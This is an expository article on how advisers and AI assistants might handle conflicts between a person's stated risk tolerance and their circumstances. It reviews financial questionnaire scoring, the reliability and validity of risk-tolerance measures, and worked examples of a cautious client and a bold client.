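# How AI assistants should handle contradictions between what users say they want and their situation

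## Willingness to take risk, ability to bear it, and how the two conflict

People who ask for advice often say they want one thing while their circumstances, past choices or earlier answers suggest another. A saver may tell an adviser that they want no risk, and also that they want to retire on a sum that only risky investments could earn. A stated answer is what the person says in reply to a question, such as the box they tick on a form. Circumstantial evidence is everything else the adviser knows that might bear on the person's wishes or needs, such as their age, income, debts, plans and past choices. A stated answer contradicts another piece of information when the advice cannot follow both as they stand.

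Most of the evidence comes from financial advice, where firms routinely ask clients how much risk they are willing to take. When a client's answer contradicts their situation, an adviser can give it less weight because such answers are known to be noisy, show the client the contradiction and ask about it, or accept the answer but limit what is done based on it. AI assistants now face the same choice, since people ask them questions they used to take to a bank or a broker.

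### From an answer to a share of stocks

A much-studied version of the question comes from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the US Federal Reserve runs every three years. Interviewers ask which of four statements "comes closest" to the amount of financial risk the person is willing to take when saving or investing. Yao and Hanna, in *National Distribution of Investment Risk Tolerance*, tabulated the replies for 2001:

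| Statement chosen | Share of US households |
|---|---|
| Not willing to take any financial risks | 39.8% |
| Average risks, for average returns | 37.4% |
| Above-average risks, for above-average returns | 18.2% |
| Substantial risks, for substantial returns | 4.5% |

An adviser uses the person's reply mainly to decide how much of their money to hold in stocks. Schwab's *Investor profile questionnaire* (2021), a form from a large US broker, shows the trade-off between higher returns and larger losses. A mix with 20% in stocks returned 7.4% a year on average and lost 4.6% in its worst year, while a mix with 95% in stocks returned 10.3% and lost 36%.

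Firms use different methods to turn the replies into the percentage. Schwab scores the client's time horizon and risk tolerance separately and looks up the mix where the two scores cross on a chart. Its question about willingness is nearly the same as the survey's, but it offers only three replies (below-average, average and above-average risk), so a client who wants no risk cannot say so. Vanguard's *Investor questionnaire* (2025), from the US fund company, adds eleven replies into one total of up to 75 points, of which 32 depend on when the client will need the money and how long it stays invested. The MFDA, formerly the regulator of Canada's mutual fund dealers, published a sample form that places the client in one of five columns for each of five factors. It bases the portfolio on the most cautious of those placements rather than on an overall total.

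Language models don't follow a published formula. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the profiles of real American households, each with the survey question and one reply, and asked what percentage to put in stocks. For clients unwilling to take any risk, the models recommended 4% on average.

### Tolerance, capacity, required return and perception

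"How much risk is right for this person?" combines several questions, and people in the industry use the terms for them loosely. *Investor Profile*, guidance from the Chambre de la sécurité financière, a professional body in Quebec, uses "risk tolerance" to cover both the client's willingness to take risk and their finances. Grable's *Financial Risk Tolerance* (2017) uses the term only for willingness. The narrower sense is more useful here because using one term for both hides any conflict between them.

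Risk tolerance is how much financial risk a person is willing to take. Risk capacity is how much loss they can bear, given their finances, time horizon and obligations. An adviser can estimate capacity largely from records. CFA Institute's *Investment Risk Profiling* (2020), a guide from the professional body for investment analysts, rates capacity low if the client needs the money within five years. It rates capacity high only if the horizon is ten years or more, regular withdrawals are small, and the client has other income or savings for an emergency.

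The required return is the annual growth needed to reach a goal, given what the person has and will save. In CFA Institute's example, an investor who wants $3.5 million in 20 years and can save $75,000 a year needs about 8.18% annually. Needing 8.18% does not mean that markets will return that much, or that the investor could bear the losses that come with trying for it. *New Vistas in Risk Profiling*, from the same institute's research foundation, criticises firms for picking portfolios to hit a required return instead of guiding clients towards reasonable expectations.

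Risk perception is how risky a person believes an investment to be. Unlike tolerance, it can be mistaken. Two people may be equally willing to see their savings drop by a tenth, yet one of them refuses a broad stock fund because they think it could go to zero overnight. Perception also seems less stable than tolerance. *From Risk Preferences to Portfolios* (2025) cites earlier research in which perception changed with the markets while tolerance stayed fairly constant.

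CFA Institute compares choosing how much investment risk to take with choosing how fast to drive. The driver needs one speed to reach an appointment on time, the car and traffic allow another, and the driver prefers a third. An adviser combines tolerance and capacity into an overall judgement, called the risk profile, and uses it to choose investments.

Suitability is the legal standard requiring investment advice to fit the client's aims, finances, knowledge and willingness to take risk. An adviser must gather information on each and be able to show how the recommendation fits.

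### Two clients

Two invented people make the conflicts concrete.

The cautious client answers the survey question with "not willing to take any financial risks". They are 34, have a steady salary and $37,000 saved, and will not need the money for 30 years. They add $6,000 a year and want $500,000 at retirement, in today's prices. If they hold only cash and it just keeps pace with inflation, they will end up with $217,000. Reaching the goal takes a return of about 4.5% a year above inflation.

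One client is 61, will retire in two years and will then live on $180,000 of savings. They say they will take substantial risks for substantial returns.

The cautious client is able to bear risk but unwilling to take it, and the reverse is true of the bold client. A repeat of the worst year for Schwab's 95% mix would cost the cautious client about $13,300, a little over two years of saving, and they would have decades to recover. The bold client would lose $64,800. If they plan to draw $12,000 a year, that is more than five years of living expenses, lost shortly before or after their salary stops.

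The two styles of scoring give these clients very different portfolios. Suppose the cautious client has no investing experience and gives the most cautious answer to every question about attitude on Vanguard's form. The long horizon and steady salary still bring the total to between 42 and 47 points, for which Vanguard (2022) suggests half stocks and half bonds. Nobody who gives the longest time horizons can score low enough for less than 40% in stocks, however they answer the questions about attitude, though Vanguard tells users they may pick a more conservative mix than the one it suggests. The MFDA's form puts the cautious client in the first column, with no stocks.

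Suppose the bold client rents, has no debt, earns $60,000 a year until retirement, considers their income somewhat stable and calls themselves experienced. If they give the boldest answers to the attitude questions and plan to spread withdrawals over more than 15 years, they score 56 points on Vanguard's questionnaire.

| Scoring method | Cautious client | Bold client |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard: one total for everything | 50% stocks | 70% stocks |
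| MFDA: the most cautious factor decides | 0% stocks | 25% stocks |

The MFDA warns that pooled totals can put a client in a more aggressive portfolio than their answers about risk indicate. Its alternative respects the limits of both the client's willingness to take risk and their ability to bear it, which protects the bold client from a loss they could not recover from. It is less clearly a success for the cautious client, because it leaves them $283,000 short of what they said they wanted.

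CFA Institute's guide treats capacity as a ceiling on the portfolio's risk, so a client who wants more risk than they can bear has to reconsider their goals. Low tolerance "can never be ignored" either, but where the goal demands risk and the client's finances allow it, the guide recommends counselling and education, which may "nudge" the client into a riskier portfolio. Bakshi and colleagues distinguish willingness, which is for the client to state, from capacity, which depends partly on age, income and wealth. The Chambre likewise warns advisers that a long horizon does not settle how much risk a client will accept. A cautious client's age and salary therefore do not show that their stated tolerance is wrong.

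### Five kinds of contradiction

The two clients show only some of the ways an answer can conflict with something else. It helps to sort these conflicts by which things are in conflict.

| Contradiction | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer against earlier answer | Two years ago the cautious client chose "average" risks. Today they choose none, though their job and savings plan are the same. |
| Answer against another answer | The bold client accepts substantial risks, then replies on the next page that they could not tolerate any loss over 12 months. |
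| Answer against past behaviour | A client says they would hold on through a fall of a third. In the last such fall they sold everything. |
| Wish against means | The bold client wants to take large risks with money they will soon live on. |
| Wish against the person's own goal | The cautious client wants no risk, and a retirement fund that cash cannot build. |

Changed answers are common: in the Federal Reserve's data, 41% of people chose a different statement when interviewers came back two years later.

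An adviser cannot tell from a contradiction alone what caused it. The cautious client who went from accepting "average" risks to accepting none may have ticked the wrong box, in which case the adviser should use the answer the client meant to give. Or the client may have changed their mind, perhaps because a parent lost money in a crash, in which case the new answer should replace the old one.

The client may also have misunderstood the question. Someone who takes "financial risk" to mean the chance of losing everything will refuse it, but might accept a mixed fund after seeing how many dollars it lost in its worst year. Correcting the form won't help this client until somebody has explained what the words mean and asked the question again.

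The remaining possibility is that the client's aims conflict. The client understands the question and wants both an account that never falls and $500,000 at 64. Rechecking the form won't resolve this, because the form contains no error, so the client has to give something up. The MFDA's paper lists the usual alternatives to taking more risk, which are saving more, spending less or retiring later. To reach the goal while staying in cash, this client would have to save about $15,400 a year, up from $6,000.

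An adviser who treats a settled refusal to take risk as a slip puts the client's money where the client said it should not go, while one who makes the opposite mistake may leave a 34-year-old in cash for three decades. Bakshi and colleagues point out that moving a client who declines all risk into stocks either overrides a real preference or corrects a noisy answer, and that one answer is not enough to tell which.

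The same problems arise outside financial decisions. Suppose a user told an assistant last month that they do not eat fish, and now asks for a classic Caesar dressing, which usually contains anchovies. The user may have forgotten to mention the restriction, or may have started eating fish again. Quite possibly they don't know that the dressing contains anchovies. Or they may know, and be torn between wanting the classic taste and keeping to their own rule. The assistant could leave the anchovies out without saying so, ask the user, or give the classic recipe and point out that it contains anchovies. Leaving them out suits a user who didn't know about them, but annoys one who now eats fish and didn't get the classic dressing they asked for.

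Finance is nevertheless the place to study the problem, because it has records that cooking lacks. The Federal Reserve has asked the four-statement question since 1983 and added a version with a 0–10 scale in 2016. For its *2007-09 Panel Survey of Consumer Finances*, interviewers asked the same households again, so researchers can compare two answers from the same person. Bakshi and colleagues found 3,712 households where the same member replied both times. Regulators have also specified in writing what advisers must find out and how they should handle inconsistent replies. Because the advice is a number, an auditor can change the risk answer, hold everything else about the client fixed, and measure the swing, which is the change in the recommended share of stocks in percentage points.

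## Reliability: how often the same person gives the same answer

An adviser needs to know how far to trust the cautious client's refusal of risk before weighing it against their retirement goal. Researchers ask people the same question twice to see whether their answers change.

### Attitude plus noise

The usual model of an answer goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who set it out in 1904:

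answer = attitude + noise

The attitude is the person's lasting willingness to take risk. The noise is whatever else moved the answer that day, such as a bad mood or a guess between two boxes that both seemed about right. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers, across people, that comes from differences in attitude:

reliability = variance of attitudes ÷ variance of answers

If attitudes in a group have a variance of 3 and noise adds 1, the answers have a variance of 4 and a reliability of 0.75.

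Nobody can observe attitudes directly, but asking people the same questions a second time gives an estimate of reliability. If their attitudes have not changed and the noise in the two rounds is unrelated, the two sets of answers have only attitude in common, and the correlation between them equals the reliability. A correlation of 1 means that everyone keeps their place relative to everyone else, while 0 means that the first answers are no guide to the second.

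The correlation between two rounds of answers measures how well people keep their positions relative to one another, even if their answers change. If every client answered one step more cautiously the second time, the correlation would still be 1, though nobody had repeated an answer. Revelle and Condon's tutorial *Reliability from α to ω* describes Scottish pupils who took an ability test at 11 and again 69 years later. They did better as adults, but their two scores still correlated at 0.66.

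### What happens when people answer again

When adults are asked about financial risk more than once, their rank order is less stable than that, even over much shorter gaps. Bakshi and colleagues reanalysed public retest data from two studies. The Federal Reserve's 2007–09 panel used four statements, while the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, a laboratory project, had people rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10.

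| Retest | People | Correlation | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US panel, four statements, two years apart | 3,712 | 0.47 | 41% chose a different statement |
| Berlin, 0–10 rating, six months apart | 109 | 0.54 | 34% moved two points or more |
| Berlin and Basel together | 171 | 0.57 | 36% moved two points or more |

Most people who changed their answers changed them only slightly. In the US panel, just 7.5% moved two or more steps along the four statements, although one in six of the Berliners moved at least three points.

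Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the form of the question. With only four boxes, a person whose attitude is near a boundary can switch boxes after a tiny shift in attitude. Bakshi and colleagues estimated that the US answers would have had a correlation of 0.56 on a continuous scale, almost the same as the pooled Swiss and German figure.

A much larger body of data gives similar values. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 358 measures of risk preference from long-running studies of 579,114 people and computed 74,264 retest correlations over gaps of different lengths. Their model separates random error, which lowers the correlation however short the gap, from real change, which lowers it further as time passes. They estimated a reliability of 0.61, with a plausible range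 of 0.52 to 0.70, for questions that ask people how willing they are to take risks.

Behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst, were far less reliable, at 0.25. Investing tasks were the most reliable of these, at only 0.33. These results suggest that an adviser who distrusts what clients say about themselves would not get a steadier reading by having them play for money.

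Researchers conventionally look for a retest correlation of about 0.8 over one or two weeks (Zhu, Shou and Smithson, 2025, *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*). The retests above had much longer gaps, so the comparison is a little unfair. But the estimate of 0.61 is also well below 0.8, even though it already excludes the effect of real change.

### What a reliability of 0.5 means for one client

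At a reliability of 0.5, half of the variation in answers comes from attitudes and half from noise. To see what this does to one client's answer, an adviser can work out the standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of the noise:

standard error = standard deviation of answers × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose ratings on a 0–10 scale have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With a reliability of 0.5, the noise in one rating is typically 2.5 × 0.71, or about 1.8 points. To be 95% confident of including the client's own long-run average, the adviser has to allow 3.5 points on either side. A rating of 5 is then compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 1.5 to 8.5.

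Comparing two clients works somewhat better. If attitudes and noise both follow bell curves, the client with the bolder answer in a randomly drawn pair is actually bolder three times in four, compared with half the time by chance. If both answer again, their answers fall in the same order two times in three.

Results for the four-statement question are similar. In the US panel, 59% of people chose the same statement again. Based on the spread of Americans' answers in 2001, two strangers would match about a third of the time. The cautious client's answer is therefore real information about them, but a weak basis for 30 years of investing.

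These figures describe groups and would differ from one group to another. Revelle and Condon point out that the same question, with the same amount of noise, is more reliable among people whose attitudes differ widely than among people with similar attitudes. Some people also answer less consistently than others. Sahm (2007), in *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?*, found more random variation in the answers of Americans who had not finished high school and of those with lower incomes and less wealth. A reliability of 0.5 for a whole survey may therefore be too high for some clients and too low for others.

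### Why a consistent test can still give unstable scores

Asking people twice is slow and expensive, so test-makers usually estimate reliability from a single sitting. Their standard measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to the test's items correlate more strongly and when the test has more items.

The Grable–Lytton scale is a free 13-item questionnaire that many advisers use. One item asks how the person's best friend would describe them as a risk taker. Another offers a choice between $1,000 in cash and three gambles, the riskiest of which is a 5% chance at $100,000. *The Grable and Lytton risk-tolerance scale* (Kuzniak, Rabbani and colleagues, 2015) analysed the answers of 160,279 people who completed the questionnaire online and found an alpha of 0.77. The paper also cites an earlier estimate of 0.52 to 0.59 for the reliability of the single four-statement question.

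With 13 items, an average correlation of only about 0.2 between items is enough to produce an alpha of 0.77. Scores on the scale run from 13 to 47 with a standard deviation of 5.48, so the noise in one person's score is typically 2.6 points, and the 95% band extends about five points either way. Relative to the spread of scores, this band is considerably narrower than the band around a single rating.

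But the band only accounts for noise that differs from item to item. Kuzniak and colleagues describe reliability as a sign of how consistent answers are or will be over time, and alpha can't measure that because it comes from one sitting. Revelle and Condon divide an answer into four parts: a lasting trait, a state that depends on the person's present mood or circumstances, the person's reading of the particular wording, and random error. A state pushes all 13 answers in the same direction, so it counts as agreement when alpha is calculated.

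Suppose the bold client fills in the form on the evening of a market crash and, shaken, chooses the cautious option almost everywhere. Six months later, they choose the bold option almost everywhere. Each form looks internally consistent, but the two would lead an adviser to different portfolios. Psychologists call this kind of noise transient error, and *Recent proposals to estimate transient error within the classical test theory tradition* explains that alpha provides no way to examine it.

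*Psychometric properties of the Positive Mental Health Scale (PMH-scale)* reports an alpha of 0.91 among psychosomatic patients, which means their answers to the different items were highly consistent with one another. Yet their scores six weeks apart correlated at only 0.40, so a first score was a poor guide to the second. This doesn't make it a bad scale, since some of the patients may really have got better or worse in the meantime.

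### How much more questions help

Adding questions makes a score more reliable because the variance due to attitude grows faster than the variance due to noise. If three questions each have a reliability of 0.47, the figure from the US panel, and each answer has a variance of 1, then attitude accounts for 0.47 of that variance and noise for 0.53. When the three answers are added up, the same attitude is counted three times, which multiplies its variance by nine, to 4.23. The noise differs from question to question and partly cancels out, so its variance only triples, to 1.59. The reliability of the sum is 4.23 ÷ (4.23 + 1.59), or 0.73.

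The Spearman–Brown formula gives the result for any number of questions *k* that each have a reliability *r*:

reliability of the total = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Reliability rises from 0.47 with one question to 0.64 with two, 0.82 with five and 0.90 with ten. Most of the gain comes from the first few added questions, which makes the three-question version attractive for a form that clients have to finish.

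The formula holds only for parallel questions, which measure the same attitude equally well and have unrelated noise. Real questions don't fully meet these conditions. Thirteen parallel questions, each with a reliability of 0.47, would have a combined reliability of 0.92, but the 13-question Grable–Lytton scale has an alpha of 0.77. Bakshi and colleagues use the formula to argue for averaging several items, but they did not test such a scale.

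In the pooled data, Bagaïni and colleagues found that the number of items in a measure explained less than 0.1% of the differences between retest correlations. This is weaker evidence against longer forms than it looks, because most of the self-report measures had one item and most of the behavioural tasks had many. The data therefore offer few fair comparisons between short and long versions of the same measure.

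A client's mood that day can also affect the answers to all three questions on a page, and adding the answers up doesn't remove that effect. Spreading the questions over time would help. Bakshi and colleagues suggest keeping a returning client's past answers and averaging them, so that a bad week in March and a good one in October offset each other. The drawback is that the average is slow to reflect a real change in the client.

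### Noise or a change of mind

The calculations so far treat every difference between two answers as noise, but some clients really have changed their minds. When attitudes can move, the retest correlation has two ingredients:

retest correlation = reliability × stability of the attitude

A single retest cannot separate a question's reliability from the stability of people's attitudes, which here means the correlation between their attitudes on the two dates. The US panel's 0.47 is equally consistent with a question whose reliability is 0.47 and attitudes that did not change over two years, or with a perfectly reliable question and attitudes that changed a lot.

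Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro (2008), in *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses*, avoided this problem by making an assumption. They used the Health and Retirement Study, a US survey of older people, which asks people to choose between two jobs. One guarantees the family's current income for life, and the other has an even chance of doubling it or cutting it by a third. Follow-up questions vary the size of the possible cut. Among the 693 people who answered in both 1992 and 1994, the correlation between the two years' answers was 0.27, and almost half fell into a different category the second time.

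Kimball and colleagues assumed that preferences never change, so they counted any change in a person's answers as error. Under that assumption, their estimates imply that true differences in risk tolerance make up only about 18% of the variance in responses. They also allowed for an error that repeats whenever a person sees the same wording. For example, someone who hates changing jobs might turn down the risky job every time, whatever their tolerance for risk. That person would look perfectly reliable on a retest, so a retest correlation can overstate as well as understate how much of an answer reflects attitude.

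Sahm relaxed the assumption and let risk tolerance vary with age, income, health, job loss and the state of the economy, using answers from 12,003 people in the same survey over ten years. Risk tolerance fell by about 1.7% with each year of age and rose by 9% with each ten-point rise in an index of consumer confidence, though the latter effect faded within a year. Losing a job or falling seriously ill had no clear effect. Lasting differences between people accounted for 73% of the variation that Sahm could link to anything known about them or the economy.

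Most of the movement in the answers had no such link, so this is not clear evidence that attitudes are fairly stable. The unexplained, temporary variation was more than ten times as large as the explained variation. It counts as response error in the model, but Sahm warns that some of it may be brief but real shifts in preference. Answers were noisier among people with less schooling, which suggests error, since they may have found a question about odds and lifetime income harder to answer.

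The best evidence that people's attitudes to risk really change comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2017), in *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, compared the answers that 666 clients of an Italian bank gave in 2007 and again in June 2009. The share who chose "low return and no risk" rose from 16% to 43%. Random error in individual answers would push some up and others down, so it is unlikely to explain such a large shift in one direction. Caution increased just as much among clients who had lost nothing in the crash, so personal losses cannot fully explain the change.

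Guiso and colleagues suspected that fear had changed the answers of the bank's clients, so they showed some students five minutes of a gruesome horror film in a laboratory and then asked them about risk. These students demanded 27% more compensation for taking a gamble than students who had not seen the film, and the whole effect came from those who dislike horror films. The experiment shows that fear can change answers by about as much as the crisis did, but not that fear changed the clients' answers.

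It also makes noise harder to tell from change. An adviser planning for a client's retirement in 30 years can treat fear that wears off by evening as noise, but needs to know about fear that lasts through a two-year slump, because it may lead the client to sell at the bottom. In Italy, the clients whose answers had become more cautious sold more after Lehman Brothers collapsed, with average net sales of 5.2% of their holdings a month compared with 2.1% for the others, though a gap of that size could be chance.

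Real shifts also happen in calmer times. Yao and Curl (2011), in *Do Market Returns Influence Risk Tolerance?*, used Health and Retirement Study data up to 2006 and found that risk tolerance tends to rise and fall with the stock market. But the strength of the reaction seems to vary by place. In the US panel, which spans the same crisis as the Italian survey, the average answer rose only from 1.72 to 1.83 on a scale of 1 to 4, though individuals may have moved in opposite directions.

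Comparing reliability over a short gap and a long one can help separate noise from real change, since attitudes have less time to change in six months than in two years. Bakshi and colleagues took short-gap reliability to be between 0.57, from the Basel–Berlin ratings, and 0.68, the average for stated risk measures in that study. In the US panel, the unstable share of the answers is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53. The share due to noise is 0.43 if short-gap reliability is 0.57, and 0.32 if it is 0.68. By this estimate, 60% to 80% of the change between 2007 and 2009 was noise and the rest was real. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions in different countries.

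Another way to separate noise from real change is to ask the same question three times. If attitudes drift step by step, the first and third answers should correlate less than neighbouring ones do, while pure noise would leave all three correlations equal. The reliability is then the product of the two neighbouring correlations divided by the correlation between the first and third answers. If the neighbouring correlations are both 0.47 and the correlation between the first and third answers is 0.37, the question's reliability is 0.60, and the remaining instability is real change.

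That calculation requires each change to build on the last, with no tendency to return to the starting point. People who become frightened in a crisis and then recover break this rule, because their third answers resemble their first ones more than the model allows, and the estimated reliability comes out too low. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor violations can bias the result badly, and that the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample. Three answers are better than two, but an adviser who has them is still guessing why a particular client changed.

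### Finding the clients whose answers wobble

An adviser with one completed form and no history can still look for signs that a client's answers are unreliable. In *Trusting Clients' Financial Risk Tolerance Survey Scores*, Hartnett, Gerrans and Faff (2019) propose putting all the survey items on a common scale and taking the standard deviation of the client's answers. The standard deviation is low if the client is cautious on every item or bold on every item, and high if the client refuses a small gamble but accepts a huge one.

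Hartnett and colleagues tried this on 3,110 clients of advisory firms in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand who had each completed a 25-item questionnaire at least twice. According to CFA Institute's summary of the article (2019), clients with more scatter on the first form tended to have less stable scores over time. The fifth of clients with the most scatter differed clearly from the rest, and neither personal circumstances nor the economy readily explained why their scores changed so much. Scatter was generally lower on the second form, perhaps because people had learned how to answer it. The researchers recommend that advisers retest clients in that top fifth.

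The rule is easy to apply, and it gives a rough idea of whose answers to doubt, instead of a single reliability figure for everybody. It needs a long questionnaire, though, because a single answer can't show scatter. It would also miss the bold client on the evening of the crash, whose answers all lean the same way. And scatter is not always a mistake. A person may be happy to gamble $200 but unwilling to risk a pension, and a single score describes that coherent attitude badly. Giving that person the same form again may well produce the same scatter, and the adviser would learn more by asking about the answers that conflict.

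## Validity: what the answers measure and predict

A client's answers can be consistent and still mislead the adviser if the form measures something other than willingness to take risk. Grable warns that some tools advisers use to measure this willingness actually measure the client's time horizon or spending plans. Such a tool may be very reliable, since people usually remember when they plan to retire.

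Validity is the degree to which a question measures what its users think it measures. Three kinds matter for risk questionnaires, and an adviser can check each.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The questions are about willingness, not finances or knowledge | Change the client's income or time horizon on the form. The tolerance score should stay the same. |
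| Convergent | Different measures of willingness agree | Have the client complete two firms' forms. The results should be similar. |
| Predictive | Scores foretell what people hold and do | Record scores before a market fall. Low scorers should sell more often than high scorers. |

### What goes into the score

Grable presents five questions typical of the industry and finds that only one measures risk tolerance reasonably well. In that question, the client reads about a crash in which stocks lose 57% of their value and says whether they would buy, hold or sell. Two of the others are about when the client will withdraw money and how quickly they will spend it, which are plans rather than willingness to take risk. Even the crash question has a weakness, because there is little evidence that people predict their own behaviour well.

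Questions about plans are common in investor questionnaires. Klement's *Investor Risk Profiling* summarises a doctoral thesis in which Rice (2005) examined 131 questionnaires from American investment firms and advisers. The forms had between 1 and 49 questions, and 65% of the forms included a question about the client's time horizon. Firms generally gave every question equal weight. On 11% of the forms, clients simply picked their own risk profile or portfolio, which the form was supposed to determine.

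Adding equally weighted answers into a single total can hide a contradiction between a user's attitude and circumstances, for example on a form with two questions about each, all worth one to five points.

| Client | Willingness | Reaction to a fall | Time horizon | Secure income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold client | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Cautious client | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Client with middling answers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

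All three clients score 12 out of 20, so they get the same portfolio, say half stocks and half bonds. That may well suit the client with middling answers. The bold client wanted far more in stocks but can't safely hold even this much. If stocks fall by 40% and bonds hold their value, that client loses $36,000, or three years of planned withdrawals. The cautious client wanted no stocks. An adviser who sees only "12, balanced" has no reason to discuss the conflict with either client.

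With two subtotals, the adviser would have that reason. The bold client has 10 out of 10 for attitude and 2 out of 10 for circumstances, and the cautious client has the reverse. CFA Institute recommends this approach, in which the adviser analyses the client's need for risk, ability to take it and tolerance of loss independently before reconciling them.

A combined score can be useful. Grable accepts that questions about time horizon may be appropriate in a test designed to choose a mix of investments, but it is a mistake to call the result the client's risk tolerance. According to the trade magazine Financial Planning, the software company PlanPlus reviewed risk questionnaires for Ontario's securities regulator and considered only 16% of those in Canada fit for purpose. The faults included confusing different factors, giving one factor far too much weight, and having no way to identify highly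 risk-averse clients.

Robo-advisers, online services that use an algorithm to turn a client's answers into a portfolio, have similar problems. In *What drives robo advice*, Scherer and Lehner collected the recommendations that one of the largest American robo-advisers gave for 151,200 combinations of answers. The recommended share of stocks depended mainly on the investment goal and the time horizon.

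Tertilt and Scholz (2018) tested 13 robo-advisers in Germany, Britain and the United States. They sorted the questions into 35 groups and checked which answers affected the result. Ross (2019), in *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, a summary of their article, reports that some questions had no effect on the risk assessment. A client's answer to one of these questions could reveal something important without changing the advice.

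Most of the 13 questionnaires also had a Cronbach's alpha below the accepted minimum. Poor reliability could explain this, but so could mixed content, since there is no reason to expect people with long time horizons to also enjoy risk.

Answers to a question about willingness to take risk can also depend on the order of the options and the size of the stakes. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* reports a survey in which the order of the options significantly influenced experienced American investors' answers to common risk questions. Klement asked 489 people recruited online whether they would buy, hold or sell after a stock fell. Some saw the loss as a percentage, some as part of a $100 investment and some as part of a $10 million investment. The share who would sell was typically about a third higher in the $10 million version than in the percentage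 version.

Rice's questionnaires all used percentages or small sums, so Klement concludes that they probably make clients look bolder than they are. The experiment is only suggestive, since few people can picture owning $10 million of one stock, but it supports describing losses in the client's own money. The bold client learns more from "You could lose $64,800 of your $180,000" than from "a fall of 36%".

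### Whether different measures agree

If two questionnaires both measure willingness to take risks, a person who scores high on one should usually score high on the other. Bagaïni and colleagues tested this with 65,432 correlations between different measures. The measures covered statements of willingness, reports of how often people do risky things (such as drinking alcohol), and behavioural tasks such as lottery choices.

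| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.17 |
| Two statements of willingness | 0.41 |
| Two reports of how often people take risks | 0.21 |
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.20 |
| Measures of different kinds | about 0.1 or less |

By a convention that Zhu and colleagues cite, measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more, and none of these averages reaches that level. Statements of willingness come closest, even though their average is lowered by pairs from different areas of life, such as willingness to risk money and willingness to risk one's health. Measures from the same area agreed more closely. But people may answer similar-looking questions in similar ways out of habit, which would inflate the correlations.

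Noise also lowers these correlations. Zhu and colleagues give the standard correction:

true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Statements of willingness have a reliability of 0.61 and behavioural tasks 0.25, so an observed correlation of 0.1 between them would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.26. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the two kinds of measure would correlate only weakly even without noise. Bagaïni and colleagues reached a similar view using a different method, finding that the reliability of the measures explained less than 1% of the differences between correlations.

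Pooled data come from many surveys, which may have asked different people different questions. Frey and colleagues (2017) avoided this by giving the same people 39 measures. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* reports that average correlations were 0.08 to 0.20 between measures of the same kind and 0.03 to 0.13 between measures of different kinds. When 1,507 people went through six methods of inferring risk preferences from behaviour, the methods gave inconsistent estimates of how much risk each person wanted and of how people ranked against one another.

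Zhu and colleagues describe one explanation from earlier research. People rating their willingness to take risks may be thinking of recklessness in real life, while a lottery task varies only how widely the payoffs are spread. Bagaïni and colleagues add that skill with numbers may affect how people do on the tasks.

Using a statistical model, Frey and colleagues did find a general factor, a single score for what all 39 measures have in common, much as psychologists do for intelligence. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this factor captured 61% of the variation that the model explained. Among 109 people retested after six months, the two scores correlated at 0.85. So people do seem to have a lasting general attitude to risk, though it would be impractical for an adviser to give a client 39 tests to measure it. The model also put financial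 risk-taking and choices between lotteries on separate factors, so a lottery game may be a poor substitute for a question about investing.

Suppose the cautious client refuses all financial risk on the form, then gambles freely in a lottery game on the adviser's website. If scores on the form and the game follow bell curves and correlate at 0.1, the adviser learns almost nothing from the game about the client's willingness to invest, because a person who is bolder than average in the game is bolder than average on the form only 53% of the time.

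### What scores say about later behaviour

Most clients and advisers care more about whether the client will sell everything in a crash than about whether two forms agree. Grable cites guidelines under which a correlation with behaviour is useful above 0.35, of some use from 0.21 to 0.35, and a problem below 0.11. These thresholds are low because many things besides attitude affect what people do with their money.

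In an invented example, 50 of an adviser's 100 clients score low on risk tolerance and 50 score high. In the next crash, 20 of the low scorers and 10 of the high scorers sell. The correlation between score and selling is only 0.22, yet low scorers are twice as likely to sell. The adviser could sensibly use the scores to decide which clients to call first, but it would be a mistake to predict that any particular low scorer will sell, since 30 of the 50 do not.

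Evidence of this kind is scarce. Guillemette, Finke and Gilliam (2012) used answers from 2,050 people who completed a commercial 25-item questionnaire between November 2009 and October 2010. Their average age was 56, and 62% had a net worth of at least $500,000. The researchers built three two-question measures and tested how well each explained which of seven portfolios people preferred.

| Information used | Variation in preferred portfolio explained |
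|---|---|
| Personal details only (such as age, income and wealth) | 11% |
| Details and willingness to let living standards vary | 16% |
| Details and attitude to losses | 28% |
| Details and the person's own account of the risks they take | 33% |
| Details, attitude to losses and own account | 40% |

Adding the questions about living standards to the last of these combinations made almost no difference. This fits poorly with economic theory, which defines risk tolerance as willingness to let living standards vary. Plain questions about losses and past risks did better. Both also better explained whether people had recently moved their investments towards lower or higher risk, with the questions about losses doing slightly better than those about past risks.

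These results are weaker evidence of prediction than they appear. The preferred portfolio and the account of recent changes were both answers on the same questionnaire. If someone says they take large risks and then picks a risky portfolio, that shows only that their answers were consistent over a few minutes. People also answered after the crash, so a person who sold in 2008 might describe themselves as sensitive to losses because they remember selling.

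Testing whether clients' answers predict selling in a market fall requires scores from before the fall and records of trades during it. The 2007 and 2009 surveys of Italian bank clients come close, but they linked selling to a change in a client's answers, and that link may have been due to chance. They don't show that the 2007 answers identified the sellers in advance.

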